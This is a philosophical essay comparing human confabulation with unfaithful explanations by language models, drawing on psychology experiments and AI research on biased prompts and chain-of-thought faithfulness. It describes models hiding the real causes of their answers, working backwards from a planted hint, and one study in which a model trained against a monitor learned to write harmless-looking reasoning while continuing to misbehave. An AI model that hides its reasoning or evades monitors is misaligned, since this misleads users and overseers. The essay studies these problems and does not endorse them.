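# Human confabulation and unfaithful self-explanation in language models: does the parity hold?

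## What is being compared

Confabulation is giving a sincere but ill-grounded explanation without access to the real cause. It is a symptom of memory damage, but healthy people also confabulate when they explain everyday choices. Language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, do something that looks much the same. When asked to explain an answer, a model often gives a fluent explanation that leaves out the part of the input that drove the answer. Computer scientists call such an explanation unfaithful because it misrepresents what produced the answer.

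Some writers conclude that people and models explain themselves equally badly. Others reply that people tend to act on the reasons they have given, so even a mistaken explanation can guide what they do later, and that this does not happen in models.

### One vacancy, two screeners

Suppose a recruiter and a language model each screen CVs for the same job. Each compares two candidates with similar records and picks the one listed first. If the order had been reversed, each would have picked the other candidate. When asked why, both cite the chosen candidate's work experience, and neither mentions the order.

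The office example combines the findings of two well-known experiments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) studied people choosing stockings, and Turpin and colleagues (2023) studied language models answering multiple-choice questions. In both, position influenced the choice, but the explanations didn't mention it.

It is also fairly realistic. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), a paper on how people search through pools of applicants, treats it as established that people favour items near the top of a list. It also describes a screener who takes the first few good-enough candidates, so that a strong applicant further down may have no chance. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs from 70 professions and asked which candidate suited the job better. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and the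 preference was statistically significant in 21 of the 22. Rozado extracted only the chosen name from each written answer, so the study shows an order effect but not whether the models acknowledged it.

The direction of the order effect is less settled. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four other models, and all four picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The example works as long as order has some effect, whichever position it favors. List order is then a biasing feature, a part of the input that shifts the answer without giving a good reason for the shift.

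### What counts as a bad explanation

Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* (2017) provides the standard framework for the recruiter's case. It quotes a definition by Coltheart and Turner (2009), on which a person confabulates when she does not know or cannot access the answer to a question about herself, answers anyway instead of saying "I don't know", and does not intend to deceive. The definition does not require the answer to be false. Bortolotti agrees with this, since someone with no access to the cause might still name it by luck. A confabulation is faulty because nothing relevant supports it, even if it happens to be true.

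Bortolotti's own hypothetical hiring case is close to this one. A company director picks Tim over Arya and cites his confidence and greater relevant experience, but Arya matched him on both, and implicit bias drove the choice. Bortolotti allows for two other readings of answers like the director's. The director may have sincerely believed that Tim had more experience and chosen him on that belief, in which case she has explained her choice correctly but is wrong about the CVs. Or she may have heard "why him?" as a request for a justification, in which case she was not reporting a cause. Both readings make explanations harder to score.

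A model can explain its answer afterwards, when asked why, as the recruiter does. It can also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Because it comes first, a chain of thought could have contributed to the answer, whereas the recruiter's explanation came too late to have caused her choice.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out what a faithful chain of thought would need:

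- The steps must be causally relevant. If someone can swap a step for its negation and get the same answer, the step was doing nothing.
- The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, and not on some ulterior factor.
- The reasoning must be complete, in that it discloses every critical cause.
- The reasoning should be sound by ordinary standards, though they relax this one, since a model may faithfully report bad reasoning.

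This account does not require a record of every internal computation, but the screening model still fails on completeness because list order was a critical cause and the text never mentions it.

Confabulation, by definition, requires the speaker to be sincere, whereas an explanation is unfaithful whenever it doesn't match what caused the answer, even if the model left out the cause deliberately. Calling a model's omission "confabulation" therefore assumes that the model is sincere, which the mismatch alone cannot show.

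The usual measure for models is the verbalisation rate, which is how often the explanation mentions a biasing feature when that feature changed the answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, compute it by giving a model two versions of an application that differ in a single cue, then reading the explanations wherever the decision flips. An explanation counts as mentioning the cue if it discusses the cue's role in the decision, even if only to dismiss it as "not a factor", but not if it merely repeats the cue. In one of their loan-approval tests, a sentence identifying the applicant as a member of a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In the pair they print, the model describes the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version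 and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

The loan case also shows why a low verbalisation rate does not make the stated reason false. Debt may matter a great deal to the model's decisions in general, even where religion changed the outcome. Naming a real cause while omitting another is a different fault from naming something that had no effect.

An avowal is a first-person statement of one's own reason, belief, preference or value, such as "I chose her for her experience." An endorsement is an avowal in which the speaker also affirms that the reason or value is one to act on, such as "experience is what I go by for this job." The recruiter's remark would usually be taken as both. A model can produce either sentence, but for now the terms describe only the form of its output, because whether it has the reasons or values it states is part of the dispute.

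### Backward accuracy and forward effect

The recruiter's remark invites two questions, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Backward accuracy is how well an explanation identifies what caused the past answer: did experience in fact produce this choice? Forward effect is how much giving the explanation changes later behaviour towards what it says. For a stated reason R,

forward effect = P(later act fits R, given that R was avowed) − P(later act fits R, given that R was not avowed),

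where an experimenter, and not the speaker, determines who avows.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two hundred recruiters each choose between two candidates. The experimenter decides at random which candidate is listed first and, separately, which has more relevant experience. When the first-listed candidate has more experience, 80% of the recruiters choose her, and when she has less, 80% still do. Experience therefore made a difference of 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, while moving a candidate from second place to first raised her chance of being chosen from 20% to 80%. Any of these recruiters who says "I went by experience" has named a factor that had no effect on the choices, and scores zero on backward accuracy.

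(This takes two things for granted. Experience did not attract some recruiters and repel just as many others, which would also average out to zero. And list order did not work by making the first candidate *seem* more experienced. If it did, a belief about experience really was behind the choice, and varying the CVs would not reveal it.)

Now the recruiters are randomly split into two groups of 100. The first group has to explain their choice, and all of them cite experience. The second group spends the same time describing the two CVs and gives no reason. A week later, everyone sees two new candidates, with the more experienced one shown second. Of those who gave no reason, 20 choose her, as expected from their old habit. Of those who cited experience, 55 choose her. The forward effect is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35.

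The same test on the screening model would use 200 conversations. In half of them, the model's explanation stays in the input when the next pair of CVs arrives, and in the other half, the model writes no explanation. Suppose it picks the more experienced candidate in 20 of the 100 conversations in each half.

| Invented figures | Recruiters | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose first-listed candidate when she had more experience | 80% | 80% |
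| Chose first-listed candidate when she had less experience | 80% | 80% |
| **Difference made by the stated reason (backward accuracy)** | **0** | **0** |
| Later chose the more experienced candidate, after citing experience | 55% | 20% |
| Later chose the more experienced candidate, without having cited it | 20% | 20% |
| **Forward effect** | **0.35** | **0** |

The recruiters' explanation of their first choice is still false, whatever they do a week later, because experience had no part in that choice. A large forward effect can also be harmful. If they had cited a foolish reason, they would have followed it more consistently in later choices.

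### Why the coin toss matters

Skipping the coin toss and just asking recruiters what they value would be much easier, but it wouldn't show whether the statement affects later choices. Recruiters who say "experience" would probably go on to pick experienced people. But some recruiters cared about experience all along, and that could produce both the statement and the later choice, even if the statement itself had no effect.

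Another invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Of 200 recruiters, 100 care about experience and 100 do not. Without being prompted, 90 of those who care say they do, and so do 10 of those who don't. On the next vacancy, the recruiters who care pick the more experienced candidate 80% of the time and the others 20% of the time, whether or not they said anything. So 72 + 2 = 74 of the 100 who said they care pick the more experienced candidate, compared with 8 + 18 = 26 of the 100 who kept quiet. This gap of 0.48 is bigger than the forward effect in the table, but the avowals caused none of it. If a coin decided who had to cite experience, each group would contain about 50 recruiters who care and 50 who do not, so about 50 in each group would pick the more experienced candidate and the gap would disappear.

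In models, too, an explanation and the decision that follows it can share a cause. An instruction at the start of the conversation to weigh experience heavily could shape both. So could training, which may dispose a model to write about experience and to base its choices on it. A match between the explanation and the decision is therefore weak evidence that the explanation affected the decision. To test whether it did, an experimenter has to add or remove the explanation and hold everything else fixed.

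Random assignment is harder with people, because they may not give the reason the experimenter wants. If only 70 of the hundred recruiters cite experience, comparing those 70 with everyone else reintroduces the common cause, because those recruiters chose to cite experience. The safe comparison is still between the two randomly assigned groups, but it measures the effect of being asked, which may differ from the effect of citing experience. Alternatively, the experimenter can ask each half to argue for a different reason, so that both groups do the same amount of explaining and only its content differs.

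### Three claims of parity

"People are no better" can mean at least three things.

**Omission parity** is the claim that people and models both leave causes out of their explanations, though not necessarily equally often. It concerns backward accuracy and completeness.

**Standards parity** is the claim that humans and language models should be held to the same standard of explanation. Its best-known support is the equal opacity argument, which holds that human decisions are as hard to see into as machine decisions, so machines should not face a higher standard. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues along these lines, reviewing evidence that much human decision-making also has transparency problems and warning that automated decisions face "an unrealistically high standard". Omission parity alone does not establish this conclusion, because someone could accept that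 recruiters and models both omit causes and decide that the standard for recruiters has been too low.

**Endorsement parity** is the claim that endorsing a reason has no effect on what either a human or a language model does next. Proponents of the mindshaping view deny this for humans, because they hold that ascribing mental states to others or oneself helps to make behaviour fit the ascription.

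The table shows that omission parity can be true while endorsement parity is false. Recruiters and model are equally wrong about their first choice, for the same reason and to the same degree, and only the recruiters' words have any effect on the second. So experiments that establish omission, however many there are, cannot establish that endorsements are idle. Bortolotti says as much about the stockings: nobody knows whether people who claimed to choose a pair for its texture would choose the softest pair at the next survey. (She adds that if they did not, it would be no mark against their self-knowledge.)

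The difference would matter to a rejected applicant who is told that she lacked experience. She may want to know whether that is really why she was rejected, and whether two more years in the trade would help her next time. It is not why the invented recruiters rejected her, but the advice is still of some use if she applies to them again, because they now partly judge applicants by the reason they gave. The invented model gives her the same explanation, but acting on it does not help her at all. If real recruiters and real models differ in this way, standards parity is also in some difficulty, because the same explanation would be more useful from a recruiter than from a model.

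## The view that people and models explain themselves equally badly

Omission parity has experiments behind it on both sides. The human ones are much older, and the best known of them involved stockings.

### Stockings, detergent and two cords

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports two studies in which passers-by judged clothing in what looked like a consumer survey. In one, 52 people chose the best-quality pair from a row of four pairs of nylon stockings and then explained their choice. The four pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. In the other, 378 people judged four nightgowns, which did differ, and again heavily favoured the one on the right.

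No one in either study mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer", as though they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was insane.

The omission is easy to see with the identical stockings, because whatever a shopper praised in the pair she picked, the other three pairs had it too. (Critics dispute what this shows about self-knowledge, and a later section covers their objections.) With the nightgowns, someone who praised the fabric may have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the preference for items on the right by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to sway people with the smell of the garments. They could only guess at its cause, suggesting that people may have been shopping around and held off on the first things they saw.

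Their word-association study had a tighter design. Eighty-one male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to influence a later answer. For instance, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to say "Tide" more often when later asked to name a detergent than students who had never seen the pair. All eight cues made the target word more frequent, on average doubling it from 10% to 20%. Immediately afterwards, the students explained why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never cited one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

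Some of those answers may have been correct. If 10 students in 100 name the target without the cue and 20 name it with the cue, then roughly half of the cued students who named it would have done so anyway, and for them the mother's choice of detergent may be the right explanation. Because nobody can tell which students those were, Nisbett and Wilson compared totals. When they asked directly about the cues, about a third of the students said that the words had probably influenced them. For each target word, they divided the number of students who claimed an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had really influenced. A group with good insight should score near 100%. The scores varied so much, from 0 to 244%, that the students seem to have been guessing. For some words, nobody noticed a real influence, and for one word, about 24 students claimed an influence for every 10 who were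 influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson's general theory is also that people guess. When asked what caused a choice, people use their ordinary beliefs about what causes what to pick a plausible cause, rather than remembering how they made the choice. They might cite the quality of the stockings they preferred, for example, but not their position on the right, because position doesn't seem like a plausible reason. Plausible causes are often the real ones, so on this theory people's explanations are often true, but by luck.

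An older experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, is the closest to the tests that researchers now run on models. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people missed it. After a few minutes, Maier would walk past and casually set a cord swinging. People typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked where the idea came from, they said things like "It just dawned on me". A professor of psychology described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint.

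Maier also used a decoy hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found didn't help. Some participants saw the decoy before the real hint. All of them said the decoy had helped and denied that the real hint had played any part. This makes it hard to give much credit to the third of participants who correctly named the real hint.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would misreport, so their studies do not show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life. They add that they were bad at finding these situations. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect influenced them. Their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. The studies do establish that people can miss a cause with an effect as large as four to one and still explain their choice fluently. Later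 experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend an option they never chose, support the same conclusion.

### Planting a bias in a model's input

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested language models in roughly the way Maier had tested people. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0, which are now several generations old, so the numbers are out of date, but most later tests copy the design.

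The models answered multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which the models of the day did worse than the average person. The researchers picked tasks with some room for judgement, such as deciding whether a sentence about sport is plausible or which misspelling of a film title is funny. Each model wrote a chain of thought and then its answer. The researchers planted one of two biases:

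- **Answer is Always A.** The prompt opened with a series of worked examples, and the researchers reordered the options so that the correct one was always (A).
- **Suggested Answer.** The user's message included a remark that the user thought the answer was a certain letter but was curious to hear the model's view. The researchers drew the letter at random.

They then looked at the questions where the bias pointed to a wrong answer, and measured how far accuracy fell.

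| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer, no worked examples | 36.3 | 30.6 |
| Suggested Answer, three worked examples | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| Answer is Always A | 18.7 | 4.7 |

In the worst case, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 23.3%. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

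The explanations left out the bias, and many also argued for the answer it favoured. One question asked whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the bias, Claude 1.0 wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and answered "plausible". With the bias towards (A), it wrote that the phrase is not common in soccer and probably refers to American football or golf, and answered "implausible". In a sample of 104 unfaithful explanations from the Suggested Answer test, 73% argued for the biased answer, and 15% contained no obvious error.

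Sometimes the reasoning itself lowered accuracy. When the user suggested an answer and the prompt had no worked examples, GPT-3.5 got 39.5% right if it answered straight away and 23.3% if it reasoned first. With worked examples, reasoning raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 51.7%. A bias can evidently affect the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned there.

Turpin and colleagues also tested the influence of social stereotypes. In one story, a Black man and a White woman approach the narrator; one fidgets with their pockets and the other asks about prices. The model was asked who was trying to buy drugs, then asked again with the two behaviours swapped. GPT-3.5 chose the Black man both times, and each time it cited whatever he was doing as the reason. Bortolotti's company director did much the same. If stereotypes had no influence, about half of such inconsistent pairs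 of answers should lean towards the stereotype. With reasoning, the share was as high as 62.5%, for Claude 1.0, and an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced that figure to 50.6%.

Turpin and colleagues suggest that models would misdescribe their decisions as people do because they learn from explanations that people wrote. Their paper cites Nisbett and Wilson as evidence that such explanations often misdescribe how the writers reached their decisions. Training a model on human ratings may make its explanations less accurate still, since raters reward explanations that look good. If so, the screening model resembles the recruiter partly because it learned from people.

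### Hints in reasoning models

Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, and these models mention hints more often. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put an answer into the prompt, for example "the answer is C". Barez and colleagues report that the models usually adopted the answer, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a 2025 study by Chua and Evans, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

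That is far higher than one explanation in 426. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 59% in the other, so a verbalisation rate depends heavily on the design of the test, and neither figure is a general measure of how often the model discloses what influenced its answers. Models may also mention less obvious cues less often, as happened with the applicant's religion in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test.

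Comparing these rates with Maier's "slightly less than a third" is unfair to the models, because Maier got his figure by questioning people persistently, whereas the models' rates come from reasoning in which nobody had asked about the hint. None of the stocking shoppers mentioned position without prompting, so unprompted disclosure appears to have been more common in 2025 reasoning models than among the shoppers. A later section discusses whether the two kinds of test measure the same thing. Explanations from both people and models often omit a cause that made a large difference, which is enough for omission parity.

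### How Claude 3.5 Haiku says it adds

With most models, researchers infer a hidden cause by changing the input and watching the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also traced some of the internal steps using attribution graphs, which map how features inside the network contribute to an answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using some features that calculate and others that act like a lookup table, with entries such as "add something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues point out that this explanation left out the lookup table.

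Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits the model's explanation of its addition very well. The model described digit-by-digit carrying, which nearly any text about addition would lead one to expect, instead of its own procedure, much as the shopper said what people generally look for in stockings. In one respect the model does worse than a person. In an example Nisbett and Wilson borrow from the psychologist George Miller, someone is asked her mother's maiden name and then how she came up with it. She will probably say that it just came to her, and so, unlike a confabulator, she admits that she doesn't know. People tend to be stumped by questions about memory and perception and fluent about their choices, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was fluent even about a memory lookup.

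The model got the sum right, so its account of using the school method did little harm. In a more troubling example from the same research, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a derivation that appeared to justify that answer. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

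In an appendix on similarities between model and human reasoning, Barez and colleagues discuss Nisbett and Wilson as well as split-brain patients, whose brain halves can no longer exchange information normally. The half that controls speech will explain an action that the other half started, although it has no access to the cause. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga called this half an interpreter that maintains a coherent story about what the person is doing. Language models also run many computations in parallel, but they write one word at a time. A single line of text can follow only one of those computations, and the others may matter as much. In one of the paper's examples, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144 leaves the answer unchanged, because the model has other ways of getting to 12.

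They call parts of this analogy speculative and warn against treating models as though they had human minds. The analogy still strengthens the parity view because, if it holds, compressing a parallel process into a sentence causes omissions in people and models alike. But it doesn't explain why the sentence leaves out the particular factor that made the difference. The trigonometry answer could easily have included "You also said it was 4."

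### Nobody lists every influence

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, thinks that researchers have been asking too much of models' explanations. Any nontrivial decision depends on many factors. People are unaware of some of them and would need an enormous number of words to describe the rest. We know this and don't hold it against them, so nostalgebraist sees no reason to expect a complete list from a model.

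In nostalgebraist's reading, much of the research asks whether a model's answer depends on anything besides the text of its reasoning. If it does, researchers call the reasoning unfaithful. Most human explanations would fail that test. Some versions of it would even penalise honesty. Suppose an experimenter asks which language most people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everybody in France speaks Italian. You get your voice back just in time for the last word. If you say "French", you have ignored "your own" reasoning, and the test marks you down. Researchers do something like this when they replace a model's reasoning with a corrupted version and count it as unfaithful if it still gives the right answer. (The post carries a later note in which nostalgebraist withdraws its account of how Turpin and colleagues' experiment works, though not its conclusions.)

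Nobody can list every influence on a decision, but that excuses leaving out only the minor ones. The influences in the cases that started the argument were large. The suggested answer lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 36 points, and position made a pair of stockings nearly four times as popular. Barez and colleagues ask only for the critical causes, and both the models and the shoppers fail to give them. If anything, this makes omission parity look stronger, because people and models both leave out causes too large for the excuse to cover.

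### From equal opacity to equal standards

Getting from omission parity to standards parity takes a further step. The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues supply it in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Their equal opacity argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot reliably report the processes behind their decisions, and often invent a rationale afterwards.
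2. We accept their reasons anyway, even when they decide on bail or a loan.
3. Those reasons are good enough because they justify the decision in terms of beliefs and aims, which is what the people affected can use. Nobody asks a judge for her brain states.
4. An automated system can come with reasons of the same kind.
5. So it is a double standard to insist that the system also reveal its inner workings.

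Zerilli and colleagues published this before chatbots were widely used, and they had in mind deep-learning systems that score and classify people. To illustrate human decision-making, they quote a researcher who says that with loan officers, much depends on the first few seconds and on how well dressed the applicant is. For the third premise, they draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a thing's behaviour by its beliefs and desires while ignoring how it works inside. In their example, Mary stays in on a Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A description of her neurons would explain her evening less well, at least to someone deciding whether to invite her out next week.

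In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that no AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should be used unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that meant delaying the use of deep neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that no judge or doctor meets that standard. They worry that enforcing it would mean using simpler and less accurate systems in the fields where better decisions would do the most good.

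Zerilli and colleagues suspect that we ask more of machines than of people because we overrate how transparent other people are. Later research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, described by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, similarly attributes the demand for explainable algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how humans decide.

But this diagnosis weakens the second premise. If we accept the recruiter's reasons only because we wrongly think they describe what moved her, our acceptance is no evidence that such reasons are good enough. An employer who found out that a recruiter was choosing whichever CV came first would start shuffling the CVs rather than excuse the habit.

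The argument is also hard to apply to the screening model. Zerilli and colleagues object to explanations that are too long or technical for the people who receive them. The explanation the model omits, "You came second on the list", is neither. It mentions no weights or circuits, and a rejected candidate would understand it at once. It is an ordinary fact at the level where they say explanations should stay. Explanations at that level should also help others predict behavior. If Mary stayed in because her sister told her to, "I'm saving for a house" will mislead her friends about whether she will go out next Saturday. Turpin and colleagues judge a model's explanation by much the same test, asking whether it gives a reader the right idea of how the model will answer other questions. The equal opacity argument may therefore justify accepting explanations that leave out a model's internal workings,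 but it does not justify accepting ones that give the wrong reason.

A defender of parity can answer that people also give wrong reasons for their actions and keep their jobs. That is true, but it makes the case for holding people and models to the same standard depend on what we happen to tolerate.

### Are hidden human processes safer?

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill does not dispute the claim about human opacity but rejects the inference from it. Hill argues that we should judge a hidden process by what it might lead to. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are stable and similar across people. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and have different goals. Hill's extreme example, a standard one in the literature on AI risk, is a machine that carries out its instructions by turning the universe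 into paper clips. No human official would decide to do that, however little insight she had into her own mind.

Discrimination is the more everyday worry. Hill argues that people will go on being racist in familiar ways, but an AI system may be racist in unfamiliar ways that are harder to detect. A plausible explanation would then be no reassurance, since it would hide the bias an inspector needs to find. Zerilli and colleagues had answered the charge of bias by saying that people are biased too, and that updating software is like sending professionals on training courses. Hill thinks this answer works only if the machine's biases are copies of ours.

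Order effects offer a small test of how uniform people are, and they vary among both models and people. Rozado's models and Roy and colleagues' leaned in opposite directions. People tend to favour the top of a list, but the stocking shoppers favoured the last pair in the row. Nisbett and Wilson, though professional psychologists, could not predict which features of a situation would sway their subjects. Hill therefore overstates how predictable human minds are under small everyday influences. Hill's view is more convincing about disasters, because the worst that loan officers and recruiters do has a long record and institutions have developed in response, whereas a model released last month has no such record.

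The best reply to Hill separates safety from explanation. If hidden processes may be dangerous, someone should test them, but asking the model for a fuller account of itself is a poor way to do that. A model that leaves out the hint in most of its explanations will probably leave it out of longer ones. Running the models on the same CVs in both orders revealed the order effects. Zerilli and colleagues could accept Hill's objection as a reason to test machines more strictly for safety and still maintain that a rejected applicant is owed the same kind of reasons whether a person or a machine rejected her.

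Faults are a harder case for Zerilli and colleagues. Suppose the screening software silently drops the second page of every CV, and the model rejects people for lack of experience. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims would be accurate, since the model judged from the evidence it had that they had too little experience. But that explanation is useless, because the applicants need to know about the missing page, which is a fact about the mechanism. Zerilli and colleagues can respond that the same is true of people. If a recruiter overlooked the second page because her eyesight was failing, her reasons would be just as beside the point, and we would look to her eyesight for the explanation. The rule for both would be to examine the mechanism when ordinary reasons don't make sense of what happened. They also note that draft European guidance on data protection recommends a technical explanation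 where experts need one to verify a decision. But most human faults are familiar, unlike those of a new system, so in practice the same rule would require investigators to examine the system's mechanism far more often.

Barez and colleagues also ask more of models than of people, despite the likenesses they list in their appendix. One reason is that critical human decisions leave evidence, such as official documents, that others can use to check the decision-maker's account, while people often rely on a model's chain of thought without any such check. That is a reason to start checking, which an employer could do now without demanding better explanations. Their more serious reason is that developers can unintentionally train a model to keep what it thinks apart from what it says, which people do not normally learn to do. They cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who rewarded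 a model during training for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to misbehave. A company can coach its managers in what to say to rejected applicants, but an update to a widely used model can reach managers across the country overnight, which one company's coaching cannot do.

Their remaining reason is that we aren't allowed to look inside people's heads. Nobody may make a recruiter take a lie detector test because an applicant has complained, but researchers may examine a model's internal activity as much as they like. This makes the model's omission easier to detect, though no worse than the recruiter's. Often an auditor doesn't need to look inside the model at all. The recruiter would remember the candidates if she saw them again, but an auditor can show the model the same two CVs in the opposite order in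 a new conversation, with no trace of the first, and repeat the test a thousand times in a morning.

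## The view that people's explanations govern what they do next

The main reply to parity starts from a different account of what people do when they explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson treated "I chose them for the knit" as a mistaken report, because the knit had no part in the choice. Several philosophers hold that such a remark is also a commitment, because it tells others what to expect of the speaker, and that she will usually try to act accordingly. If they are right, a false explanation of one choice can still help people predict the next.

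### Believing as a role

Suppose a friend tells you that the last train leaves at eleven, then calls a taxi at half past ten because, she says, she has missed it. You would probably ask her what she meant, rather than just revise your theory of her beliefs. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, builds an account of everyday psychology on reactions like this one.

McGeer argues that we talk about minds mainly to shape them, and that shaping them makes people easier to predict. She rejects the standard account, on which we talk about beliefs and desires roughly as scientists talk about unseen causes, guessing at the states behind someone's behaviour in order to explain and predict it. Philosophers call this mindreading. McGeer compares her own view to learning chess. A beginner learns the rules and practises, and other players correct her until she thinks in ways that make sense in the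 game. By then she can also understand her opponents' moves, because they have learned to think in the same ways. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, she tells him he can't do that rather than trying to work out what private rule he is following.

Beliefs and desires also have rules, such as rules about what the evidence entitles someone to believe or what she should do given what she wants. They are looser than the rules of chess, and people argue about them. As evidence that understanding people depends on shared rules, McGeer points out that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other. If understanding people only took a good theory of minds, she argues, non-autistic people should understand autistic people well enough. This mutual difficulty fits her account, though people may simply be best at predicting those they have had most practice with.

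Tadeusz Zawidzki, who defended the mindshaping view in a 2013 book, describes belief as something like a social role. To say "I believe that p" is to take on the role of someone who believes it. She will say yes when asked whether p, and others may criticise her if she then acts as though p were false. Even trivial avowals commit the speaker to something. Eric Schwitzgebel, in the blog post *knowing what you love* (2006), applies McGeer's ideas to a love of Chunky Monkey ice cream. Taking back that avowal is far less serious than taking back a declaration of love for a person, but someone whose loves and values changed constantly and for no reason could hardly remain a normal member of a community.

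### Making it true

When someone says she is bored or wants the window seat, others normally take her word for it. Philosophers call this first-person authority. Confabulation threatens the obvious explanation for it, which is that she knows her own mind better than anyone else does.

In a 2008 paper, McGeer argues that people have "maker's knowledge" of their own minds. A speaker can say what she believes or intends because it is up to her to make it so. Someone who announces that she is leaving at six, for example, needs no evidence about her habits. In the 2015 paper, McGeer adds that a person can be wrong about herself and still keep her authority about her own mind if she adjusts when others call her to account.

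Richard Moran, in a 2001 book, argues that people make such a statement true mainly by deliberating. When asked what I believe, I consider the reasons and make up my mind. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, think deliberation is often too weak to do this. In their example, a parent sincerely concludes that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. Repeating the reasoning changes neither the conclusion nor the hours, and the spouse eventually stops listening. The spouse wants the parent to find out what keeps them at work and do something about it. Similarly, de Bruin (2016), in *First-person Folk Psychology*, describes a smoker who keeps concluding that she should stop, and whose partner suggests that she ask her friends not to give her cigarettes.

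Moran thinks people who manage themselves in this way treat their own minds as they would treat someone else's. Strijbos and de Bruin reply that managing oneself for good reasons is a way of taking responsibility. A recruiter who says she judges candidates by experience, but suspects that the order of the CVs also influences her, can ask a colleague to shuffle them. This doesn't seem to make her less of an authority on her own standards.

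De Bruin and Strijbos (2019) distinguish two ways people can close the gap between what they say and what they do. They can change their actions to fit their avowals, which is upward self-regulation, or change their avowals to fit their actions, which is downward self-regulation. The recruiter who cites experience and then starts reading the employment history first is regulating herself upward. If she looks back over a year of decisions, sees that she kept choosing the first name on the list, and says "apparently I go by the order", she is regulating herself downward. On their account, first-person authority depends on the ability to do both, and people who systematically do neither lose it.

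People's explanations affect their later decisions only when they self-regulate upward. The recruiter who regulates downward explains her decisions more accurately but doesn't change how she makes them. She still chooses the first applicant on the list over the second, though she now tells the second the real reason.

De Bruin and Strijbos do not ask for perfect consistency between what people say and what they do. They think someone who could explain away every mismatch would make others suspicious, and that people must also be able to admit mistakes.

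### The stockings again

De Bruin and Strijbos accept that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were unaware of the gap between their reasons and the cause of their choice. But the study did not test whether the shoppers could close that gap once they knew about it. De Bruin and Strijbos predict that shoppers who accepted the experimenters' explanation and then took part again would probably cite position, which would be downward self-regulation.

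They cite no test of this prediction, and there are reasons to doubt it. The shoppers firmly denied that position had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it. De Bruin and Strijbos discuss a similar reaction in a choice-blindness experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who secretly swapped the abstract patterns people had chosen. Of those who missed the swaps, 85% believed they would have noticed one in a similar experiment, and some questioned the experimenters' account of what had happened. De Bruin and Strijbos expect that a video of the swap would have convinced them.

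It probably would. But a shopper who cites position after watching a video may only be repeating what she has just learned. If she would say it whether or not position swayed her this time, she knows no more about this choice than she did about the last. A more informative test would be to tell half the shoppers about the effect, give everyone stockings that really differ, and see whether the informed half still favour those on the right.

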